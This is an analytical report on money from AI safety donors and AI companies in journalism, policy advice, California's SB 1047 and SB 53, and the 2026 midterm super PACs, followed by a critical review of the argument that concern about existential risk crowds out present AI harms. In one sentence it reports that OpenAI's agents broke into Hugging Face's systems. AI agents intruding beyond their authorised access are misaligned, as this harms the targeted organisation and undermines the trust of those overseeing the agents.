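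NBC should have disclosed the connection from the start, but the connection was weak. The Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025) says the institute's $150,000 was for the story grants, which are separate from the fellowship. The sum is less than 1% of what Tarbell has received.

OpenAI declined to comment to Semafor. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and Vox Media said the fellows answer to the newsrooms' editors, not to Tarbell, though none would discuss it on the record. Crosson called it "telling" that OpenAI attacked the funding instead of the findings. Coefficient said it had no involvement in coverage. Its spokeswoman, Naina Bajekal, used to be executive editor of Time, which has had four fellows.

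Semafor took on a Tarbell fellow in 2025 and ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani thinks that Tarbell's fellows have produced real scoops, including some critical of Anthropic, but that editors should think twice about reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view.

*$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile commentary from Dossier, makes a better argument than its title suggests. It calls choosing which pitches to fund a form of editorial power, which Tarbell uses before the stories are written. When the judges disagree about a story grant, Tarbell's staff decide. Tarbell can use this power without any order from a donor and without breaching any firewall Crosson describes. Dossier goes further and calls the whole arrangement an influence operation, a claim that would need evidence of a plan.

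Other funders want a different kind of AI coverage. Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* introduces nine journalists who will investigate topics such as surveillance and governments' use of AI. It accuses big technology companies of capturing the media through grants and of pushing "extinction narratives". Each Pulitzer fellow gets up to $25,000, so the nine cost at most $225,000, about as much as two or three Tarbell fellows. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because Tarbell pays a full salary, while Pulitzer's fellows mostly report for outlets they already work with.

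### Whether funded reporting is different

No published study seems to compare donor-funded reporting on AI with other reporting on AI. The closest is the Washington Examiner's review of articles by the 2025 fellows, which found that safety and regulation were among their most common topics. Other AI reporters also cover these topics often, and the Examiner did not compare the rates. Many of the stories it lists are about chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, biased models or the energy that data centres use. These are mostly present harms, so the stories would do little for a donor who only wanted to spread fear of extinction.

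A proper study would compare fellows' stories with AI stories by other reporters at the same outlets in the same months. Coders who did not know who had paid for a story would record its topic, its tone and whom it quoted. Also comparing fellows' stories with those of applicants who reached the newsroom interviews but narrowly missed a place would help separate the fellowship's effect from the opinions fellows already held.

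Such a study would need a lot of reporters. Say that 30% of ordinary AI stories quote someone from a group that Coefficient funds, and 40% of fellows' stories do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of stories needed in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 353

But one reporter's stories tend to resemble each other. With 20 stories per reporter and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the number of stories needed rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, to about 1,020 stories, or 51 reporters, in each group. Tarbell had made 25 placements by September 2025 and planned 20 more for 2026, for a total of 45, so researchers may have to wait for another year's fellows.

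Even then, they would know only whether fellows write differently. To find out whether Tarbell changes what a newsroom covers, they would also have to compare the newsroom's whole output before and after a fellow arrived, because editors might move another reporter off the subject. At least one experiment has tested how readers react, which is a separate question.

### AI companies and prediction markets as paymasters

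AI companies have put far more money into news organisations than Tarbell has. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, a reported $250 million or more over five years for the use of its journalism. One year of that deal is worth nearly twice Tarbell's total income since 2022. Vox Media signed a deal with OpenAI the same month, so Future Perfect's reporters now cover OpenAI, which pays their employer, and another AI company that the founder of one of their funders invested in.

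OpenAI also pays for fellowships at the Lenfest Institute, which supports local news (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). Half of the new $10 million is credit for OpenAI's own products, so the gift may bring it future business. These fellowships are about using AI in newsrooms, whereas Tarbell's are about reporting on AI, so OpenAI has less influence over particular stories. But an editor whose newsroom relies on OpenAI's money still has a reason to be careful with stories about the company.

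The prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket want publicity. CNN and CNBC signed deals with Kalshi in December 2025, and Dow Jones, the part of News Corp that publishes The Wall Street Journal, signed one with Polymarket a month later. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Future of Journalism When Prediction Markets ‘Financialize Everything’* reports that in such deals the newsroom usually gets money and data, and the company gets attention. Trading on the two markets doubled between May and July 2026 to $53 billion a month, so they can afford to pay well.

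| Who pays | What the newsroom gets | What the payer gets | Main conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety donors | Salaries and grants | More reporting on AI and its risks | The donor's grantee picks the candidates or pitches |
| AI companies | Licence fees, cash, product credits | Text for their products, goodwill | The newsroom covers a company that pays it |
| Prediction-market companies | Money and data | Publicity and new customers | A news report can decide who wins a bet |

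Bettors threatened Emanuel Fabian over his missile report, which shows how bad the last of these conflicts can get. Kalshi and Polymarket also advertise their prices as more accurate than journalists and pollsters, an odd claim to make to a media partner's audience. Kate Knibbs, who covers the industry for Wired, told the Review that individual journalists are still pushing back against their employers' deals.

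## Policy advice, lobbying and election money

Money from this network pays for experts who advise American officials, groups that campaign for laws, and advertisements about candidates. By law, a charity can spend as much as it likes on research and fellowships, but only a limited amount on lobbying and nothing on candidates. Coefficient Giving therefore has the most influence through think tanks. Foreigners such as Tallinn may not give to election campaigns. Most of the known election money comes from other people, including Anthropic's staff.

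### Experts in Congress, think tanks and agencies

Few congressional staff know much about AI. Outside organisations have lent scientists to Congress for decades. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started in 2022 with Open Philanthropy money, trains people in technology policy, pays their salaries and places them in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows, some of them in Senate offices working on AI laws. Critics told Politico that the fellows would shift Congress's attention from present harms to distant catastrophes. They also suspected that requiring licences for advanced AI, which many people in the network favoured, would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors.

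Horizon replied that it did not choose fellows for their opinions, and Open Philanthropy said it had no part in choosing them. The offices also decide which fellows to accept and what work to give them. Two months later Politico found that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping, through a scientific association, to pay for another group of AI fellows in the Senate. An office could get free AI expertise from either side, but would have struggled to find any that wasn't paid for by a funder with a stake in AI policy.

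Politico's reporting on the RAND Corporation offered stronger evidence of influence. RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, and its staff helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI that October. The order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. RAND confirmed that it had helped but denied that donors influenced its advice. RAND's head, Jason Matheny, was still one of Anthropic's trustees when the order came out.

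Matheny had used Open Philanthropy money to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the research centre at Georgetown that Helen Toner joined. Its researchers argued for limits on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. Some joined the Biden administration, which imposed such limits in October 2022.

People from the network also went to work at the new government AI institutes. Paul Christiano joined the American one in 2024, and Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the British one before he started Resolution. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, and Tarun Chhabra, a technology official in Biden's White House, moved from government to Anthropic in 2025.

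Much of what Politico described has since lost its importance. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and his administration later removed "safety" from the American institute's name. But *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government's new Super Intelligence Force commissioned a study of AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Open Philanthropy had paid think tanks to study the same subjects, so officials evidently can share the movement's concerns without liking the movement.

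The donors' aims coincide with Anthropic's commercial interest on chip export limits. These limits slow down Chinese developers, who compete with Anthropic and who many safety researchers fear will be drawn into a race. Licensing, which Congress never passed, might also have suited an established company. But a think tank could just as well recommend rules that delay Anthropic's own models, and then the donors and the company would want different things.

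### A California bill, from SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Three groups sponsored it, which in California means that they helped to write and promote it:

- **The Center for AI Safety Action Fund** is the lobbying arm of Dan Hendrycks's Coefficient-funded institute. The fund does not have to name its own donors.
- **Encode** began in 2020 as a teenager's campaign against the use of algorithms in bail decisions, a typical AI ethics subject. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile article in the Stanford Review, names the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its backers. Encode later helped to organise the "Pacing the Frontier" letter.
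- **Economic Security California Action** campaigns mainly on economic policy and has no known tie to the movement.

The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. An early version would have created a state agency and let the attorney general sue a careless developer before anyone had been harmed. Anthropic objected to both provisions in July 2024. Wiener dropped the agency and narrowed the power to sue, and in August Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz still opposed it. Opponents also pointed out that Hendrycks had co-founded a company that tests AI models and might profit from compulsory audits. He gave up his stake in the company.

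The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it singled out models for their size, whether or not people used them for anything dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended making companies disclose more. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the group's three leaders, became an Anthropic trustee seven months later and later an executive there. Nothing suggests that he expected either job when he wrote the advice.

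Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, along these lines. Encode sponsored it too. While the legislature was debating the bill, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode for its communications about it, among other things. OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Elon Musk, who was suing it, was behind its critics. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
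|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Developers must write one and follow it | Developers must publish one and follow it |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Anthropic's position | Cautiously favourable after changes | Endorsed |

The sponsors got a law, but without the parts of SB 1047 that would have restrained companies most. The law required little new of Anthropic, which already published a safety plan. In 2024 Anthropic had disagreed with the sponsors, who wanted the state to be able to act before a disaster, but by 2025 they agreed. Anthropic's larger competitors wanted an even weaker law, or none, and the governor had his own doubts, so the outcome does not show that Anthropic had special influence.

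Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman, co-wrote the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul then set about rewriting it to resemble California's SB 53. Transformer described her changes as gutting the bill.

The AI safety groups also had an unexpected win in Washington. In summer 2025 the Senate considered a ban on state AI laws, which would have blocked both bills. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recalls that its editor, Shakeel Hashim, had complained that the safety groups kept losing "every single major policy fight". Less than a day later, Senator Marsha Blackburn abandoned a compromise she had reached, and senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Child-safety campaigners, musicians and Republican state officials had also fought the ban, so the AI safety groups can claim only part of the credit.

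They also face richer lobbyists. According to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*, Meta spent $5.8 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2025 and the chipmaker Nvidia spent $1.9 million. Anthropic spent $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000, both company records.

### Two networks of super PACs

A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on election advertising, as long as it doesn't give money to candidates or plan its advertising with them. Leading the Future, the AI industry's main network of super PACs, started in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single federal rulebook that would override state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the writer Molly White's database of election spending, lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's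 president, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million between them. The four supplied $75 million of the $80.8 million the network reported.

Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Its parent, Public First Action, is a non-profit that can keep its donors secret and do some election work, as long as that is not its main activity. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, and journalists, including those at Transformer, assumed the money would pay for election advertising.

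Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* revealed in April that Anthropic had barred Public First from using its gift for that purpose. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only when Transformer asked whether the gift broke the law against political contributions by government contractors. Public First had meanwhile benefited because politicians and other donors mistakenly thought a very rich company was behind its campaigns. Anthropic gave it another $20 million in July, under the same restriction as the first gift (Anthropic, 2026).

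The restriction is less strict than it sounds. Public First Action ran an advertisement that praised Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked viewers to urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards", which does not necessarily count as election work. The gifts may also make room for other donors' money. Lawyers usually read the tax rules to mean that a non-profit of this kind must spend less than half its money on elections:

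election spending < spending on everything else

If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend up to $40 million more of other donors' money on elections. The limit may be lower, since the authorities could apply the test more strictly.

Anthropic's employees face no such restriction. Transformer found in election records that by March 2026 they had given $401,250 to the campaigns of Bores, Wiener, Congresswoman Valerie Foushee and Manny Rutinel, a Colorado state representative. Federal law caps a person's gift to a candidate at $3,500 per election but does not cap gifts to super PACs. Citation Needed's *Public First* shows that by late October six people at Anthropic had given the network's super PACs $3.15 million, nearly eight times the total for the four campaigns. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super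 PAC* (2026) reports the largest of these gifts, from Dario Amodei.

Anthropic also set up an ordinary political committee in April. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026), employees fund it voluntarily, giving up to $5,000 a year each, and it gives to both parties. Wang emphasizes that Anthropic ranks first or second among contributors to two congressmen, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, who introduced AI bills in July. These rankings combine gifts from a company's employees and its committee; the company itself is not allowed to give to candidates.

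### How much each side spent

Which side had more money depends on what one counts.

| | Industry side | Safety side |
|---|---|---|
| Total the groups say they raised | Over $140 million by April (Leading the Future and affiliates) | Over $80 million by June (Public First Action), before Anthropic's second $20 million |
| Donations in Citation Needed's records | $80.8 million | $12.9 million by late October |
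| Spending in those records | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races by late October |
| Spending by all AI-focused super PACs up to 6 November, in Transformer's records | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |

The first row uses the groups' own figures, as reported in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). It includes money that can't go into campaigns. If Public First Action raised nothing else after June, Anthropic supplied about 40% of its money. Public First's super PACs spent about $10 million more than the donations listed in Citation Needed's records, so the public still can't see who paid for much of their advertising.

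The last two rows seem to conflict on who spent more. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, uses the second set of figures and shows why they differ. The $44.4 million includes spending by groups that Gage calls AI populists, such as Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together. These groups, whose backers include teachers' unions, Democratic donors and AI workers, care mainly about who controls AI, whereas Public First worries about catastrophe. The industry figure also seems to omit some late spending, since it includes only $3.2 million for Darline Graham, a Senate candidate in South Carolina, while Citation Needed records $5.2 million.

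Leading the Future probably outspent Public First, but everyone who campaigned for tougher AI rules spent more in total than Leading the Future, which most people would not have predicted a year earlier. By October, Leading the Future had gone a quarter without reporting a new donation, according to Hashim and Irwin.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) instead adds up all the money from AI companies, their executives and their investors, which comes to more than $180 million. It treats OpenAI and Anthropic alike, as part of an industry buying influence over its own regulation. That is a fair way to count if the worry is corporate money in general, but it doesn't help identify which rules the money supports.

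### The New York primary

The two networks fought hardest over Bores, who ran in the June Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. An early advertisement against him warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him, and Public First spent at least $13.2 million to support him, more than half of its total spending by late October. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' spending on all primaries at $50.7 million, so this contest took about two-fifths of it.

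Bores came second. Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had punished Bores for writing a law it disliked, but got a congressman who might vote much as he would have. Public First had spent 60% more than its opponent and lost. Fortune (2026) concluded a few days later that AI companies were getting very little for their money.

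### What the November results can show

After the primary, both networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats.

Backing candidates in safe seats makes a super PAC look powerful. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%, and a group that wants to frighten politicians has every reason to quote such a figure. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

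Gage lists the notable results for both AI networks, leaving out Leading the Future's safe seats:

| | Democrats backed | Republicans backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 won | 3 lost |
| Public First | 4 won | 1 won, 4 lost |

All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost. Someone who knew only the candidates' parties could have predicted 12 of the 13 results. Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House of Representatives that night. The winners included Wiener and Rutinel, two of the four candidates Anthropic's employees had supported early on.

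The populist groups did even better, since all 11 of their targets lost. Both groups targeted Jon Husted of Ohio, so the 11 targets were ten people, nine of them Republicans. Gage warns that the effect of the groups' money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

None of this proves that the money had no effect, because Graham might have lost by more without it. A better test would compare each candidate's vote with that of similar candidates from the same party whom neither network helped. Say that candidates typically do four percentage points better or worse than such a comparison predicts. With eight Republicans, the uncertainty in the average is:

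4 / √8 ≈ 1.4 points

An effect would need to be nearly three points to be distinguishable from chance. Political scientists usually find that advertising in general elections shifts the vote by less than that. The networks also chose candidates partly for their chances of winning, and this kind of calculation can't correct for that.

The results also did not measure what voters thought of either network's policies. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, looked at more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, while another promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future supported both men, and neither advertisement gave viewers any information about AI.

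Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks that anger about data centres helped the Democrats. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes outside local contests. Both can be true, since a lifelong Democrat can be angry about a data centre and still vote as usual. Concerns about electricity bills and noise are also very different from the concerns about extinction that brought effective altruists to the subject.

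The money may have more influence through what politicians expect it to do. White argues that much of Fairshake's power in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of it, and that its losses have weakened that fear. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million and says it will return for the 2028 elections. Public First has shown that a politician who supports AI rules can get millions of dollars in support, although the candidate it spent the most on lost.

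Some of Anthropic's policy proposals serve both its commercial interest and the aims of AI safety donors, such as tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on competitors who copy its models. The company also wants governments to be able to block a dangerous model, which could cost it a great deal if the model were its own. Such a law might reduce the value of its employees' shares, yet some of them gave large sums to elect people likely to pass one. Neither Anthropic nor Public First campaigns for the halt that MIRI wants, and donors who agree with MIRI have no super PAC of comparable size.

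## The argument that existential risk crowds out present harms

The data centres that angered American voters in 2026 already exist, whereas the catastrophes that most worry this network's donors have not happened. Many researchers in AI ethics believe that concern about such catastrophes comes at the expense of people whom AI harms now. Their argument has four steps:

1. The donors care more about possible future catastrophes than about harms that AI already causes.
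2. Their money creates institutes, careers and news coverage, which draw attention to those catastrophes.
3. Money, researchers and political attention are limited.
4. So biased decisions, surveillance and the treatment of workers get less of all three than they otherwise would.

The conclusion depends on what would have happened without the donors, which nobody can observe. Research on bias could grow every year and still be smaller than it would have been otherwise, so changes in its budget neither prove nor refute the argument.

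### Who makes the argument

The argument's best-known advocate is Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Her co-author Émile Torres was a longtermist philosopher before turning against the movement. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* made a similar argument, urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

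People outside AI ethics also make this argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs. Meta opposed California's SB 1047, so it had its own reasons to want politicians to worry less about catastrophes.

Some people who fear extinction rank it above present harms. Asked about Gebru's warnings, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton replied that machines replacing humans was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination (Silva and Oduro, 2026, *Whose Safety?*). Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, said that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Kamala Harris took the opposite view at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023. She asked whether it isn't "existential for her" when a woman's abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes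 (Victor Zhenyi Wang, 2024, *Contesting AI Safety*).

*Big bang, low bar* responds to *Nature* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This argument justifies giving some attention to extinction, but it doesn't establish how much. Present and future harms have also become harder to separate since 2023. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, something safety researchers had long warned about became a present harm.

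### The TESCREAL paper

Gebru and Torres made a broader attack in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. They argue that seven ideologies drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. "TESCREAL" is made up of their initials. The definitions below mostly follow Ozy Brennan's critical essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*:

| Ideology | Central idea |
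|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves, for example to live much longer |
| Extropianism | Humanity should settle space and create many kinds of posthuman minds |
| Singularitarianism | Humans will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon |
| Cosmism | Nearly the same as extropianism |
| Rationalism | The rationalist community's effort to reason better |
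| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reasoning to do the most good |
| Longtermism | Improving the long-run future is a key moral priority |

In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle and treats the next three ideologies as variations on it. Transhumanism also links the bundle to eugenics. Early twentieth-century eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children, and a second wave later in the century hoped to do it with genetic engineering and other technology. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

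Gebru and Torres conclude that the eugenicists' prejudices, including racism and ableism, "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI" (DAIR, *The TESCREAL Bundle*). They also think this movement uses the language of safety to avoid accountability. They don't accuse every individual. Globaia, which published a guide to the paper, notes that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies.

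Even if this history is entirely accurate, it isn't evidence about whether an AI system could escape human control, which depends on the system. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* accuses Torres of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging an idea by where it came from. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, for example, developed much of modern statistics and were both committed eugenicists, but AI ethics researchers rightly use their methods to detect discrimination.

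Brennan also objects that the bundle groups people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths. They share some assumptions, much as Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections, but a label that covers both men does little to predict what either will do. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who expects AI to threaten everyone's life within thirty years will put it ahead of climate change, whatever they think of future generations. The essay appeared in *Asterisk*, which Open Philanthropy helped to fund, but readers can check its logic for themselves.

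Origins might still affect whose suffering people notice, which is what Gebru and Torres care about most. But showing that the old prejudices are widespread would take a survey comparing people who work on AGI with people in similar jobs, and none seems to exist.

The paper's abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, also argues that engineers can properly test a system built for a specific purpose, but not one as undefined as AGI. This argument doesn't depend on the claims about eugenics, and many safety researchers would agree that nobody yet knows how to test AGI properly.

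### Race and the meaning of safety

Silva and Oduro looked for signs of this inheritance in published research. They start from the Jamaican philosopher Sylvia Wynter's argument that Western thought treats the prosperous white man as if he represented all of humanity. If she is right, researchers will tend to call a harm a catastrophe when it could affect him, and bias when it affects Black people.

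Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Only 11% mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Similarly, most company safety policies set thresholds for dangers such as biological weapons and hacking, but not for racial discrimination. Nvidia's and Cohere's policies partly cover it.

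The count of eight is less striking given how the papers were classified. Silva and Oduro told the models to classify a paper on social bias in language models as ethics unless it mainly treated the bias as a safety problem, so papers about race were unlikely to be classified as safety. They acknowledge this and offer other measures that don't rely on the classification. The most useful is the vocabulary of the 254 papers focused on race, only three of which described the harm in terms of safety.

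Several papers found that filters for toxic language worked badly for speakers of African American English. The papers presented this as an ethics problem, even though the filters were a safety measure. A company might have fixed the problem sooner if it had treated it as a safety failure.

None of this shows that safety research took anything away from research on race. Safety researchers left race out, but others kept studying it. The number of ethics papers that focused on race rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, a little faster than the conferences grew.

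### Whether the money would have gone to AI ethics

Specialist AI safety donors gave roughly $541 million in 2025, and little of it would otherwise have gone to AI ethics. Without its AI programme, Coefficient Giving would probably have spent more on its other causes, such as malaria and farm animals.

AI ethics has mostly relied on other foundations. DAIR started in 2021 with $3.7 million from donors that included the Ford and MacArthur foundations. In October 2025 those two and eight others promised $500 million over five years for Humanity AI, a programme on subjects such as work, education and democracy. That comes to $100 million a year, less than a fifth of what the safety donors gave. AI ethics has other funders, but the gap is probably still large. The gap doesn't show that either field took money from the other.

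Safety donors would crowd out present harms only if they drew other people away from work on them. Encode may be an example, since it moved from bail algorithms to California's bills on catastrophic risk and has reportedly received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But it has also campaigned against deepfakes, and nothing shows that it received the money before it changed focus.

Swoboda and colleagues examined how talk of extinction might distract governments and companies. For each supposed effect, such as politicians concentrating on future AI, they asked whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it takes attention from present harms. They found the argument largely unsupported. President Biden's executive order covered bias and fraud as well as dangerous models, for example, and Governor Newsom signed laws on deepfakes in the same month that he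 vetoed SB 1047. But they accept that some choices involve a trade-off, since removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, and the paper's version of the argument hardly mentions donors. Some of its evidence is also out of date. Trump revoked Biden's order, and in February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. The British change is a clear case of a public body setting aside a present harm to concentrate on more severe risks, but it probably had more to do with politics than with donors. The Trump administration had just taken office and was hostile to work on bias.

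### What the conference papers show

If safety had displaced ethics in research, ethics should have lost ground as safety grew. Silva and Oduro's counts allow a check:

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| All other papers | 6,594 (94.9%) | 17,665 (87.6%) |

AI safety research overtook AI ethics research in 2025, but both fields grew as a share of machine learning research. The critics' best evidence comes from the seven conferences on machine learning and language, where most AI researchers publish. By 2025, ethics had fallen to 4.2% of papers at these conferences, while safety had reached 6.4%.

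The subjects of these safety papers don't fit the first step of the argument very well. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and alignment training account for 72% of them. Only 28 papers study scheming, control, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. The number of safety papers rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, from 160 to 580, when companies badly needed chatbots that behaved acceptably. Commercial demand probably explains much of that growth. But these counts may understate the donors' share, because much of the work donors fund appears on forums and institutes' websites rather than at conferences.

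*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a co-authorship study by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, covers 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,874 are on safety alone, 2,959 on ethics alone and 609 on both. The two fields are nearly equal in size in this sample, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one has overwhelmed the other.

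These numbers depend heavily on how Roytburg and Miller labelled the papers. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard irrelevant papers. A paper counted as purely about safety if all its matching keywords came from the safety list. But the same word can mean different things, and much of the work they labelled as safety was about making ordinary systems reliable. Silva and Oduro checked 1,882 of these safety papers against their own narrower definition, which centres on highly capable AI, and only 27% fitted it. They counted nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers over the six years (4,226 to 2,182).

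The labels also affect the study's main result. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp. But Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by the keywords in their papers, including co-written ones. Writing a safety paper together makes both people more likely to be labelled safety researchers, which raises the figure. And 51% of these authors had used keywords from both lists, so many were not confined to one field.

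Roytburg and Miller also report that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between the camps, but their detailed results show that the 5% are authors, not papers. Of the shortest co-author chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, 88.1% ran through the best-connected 5% of authors. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Like many networks, this one is connected largely through a few people, and that has little to do with the division between safety and ethics.

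Another of their tests is better evidence of a real divide. Only 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random.

### What news about extinction does to public concern

Attention among the public is easier to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people:

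- **Study 1:** 3,000 Americans.
- **Study 2:** 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.
- **Study 3:** 4,800 Americans.

Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

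The headlines about existential risk worked as one would expect. In Studies 1 and 3 they raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms as follows:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not used | +0.12 |
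| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not used | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | not used | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After a correction for the number of tests, only the rise of 0.18 is clearly more than chance. The fall of 0.42 is the one result that supports the critics, and it only just missed the usual threshold (p = 0.051). Study 3 was larger and did not repeat it. Its reported p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.29:

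0.11 ± 0.29 = −0.18 to +0.40

So a fall as large as 0.42 is very unlikely, at least among Americans. Respondents also thought immediate harms were much more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

Reading five headlines in one sitting is a weak substitute for years of news coverage. More importantly, respondents can report being very worried about both extinction and biased hiring software, but a foundation can't spend the same dollar on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, saying that the experiments count against the idea that individuals get distracted but leave open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

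Campaigners who fear a catastrophe may have good reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They conclude that concern about AI rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, and that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure.

### Work the two fields could share

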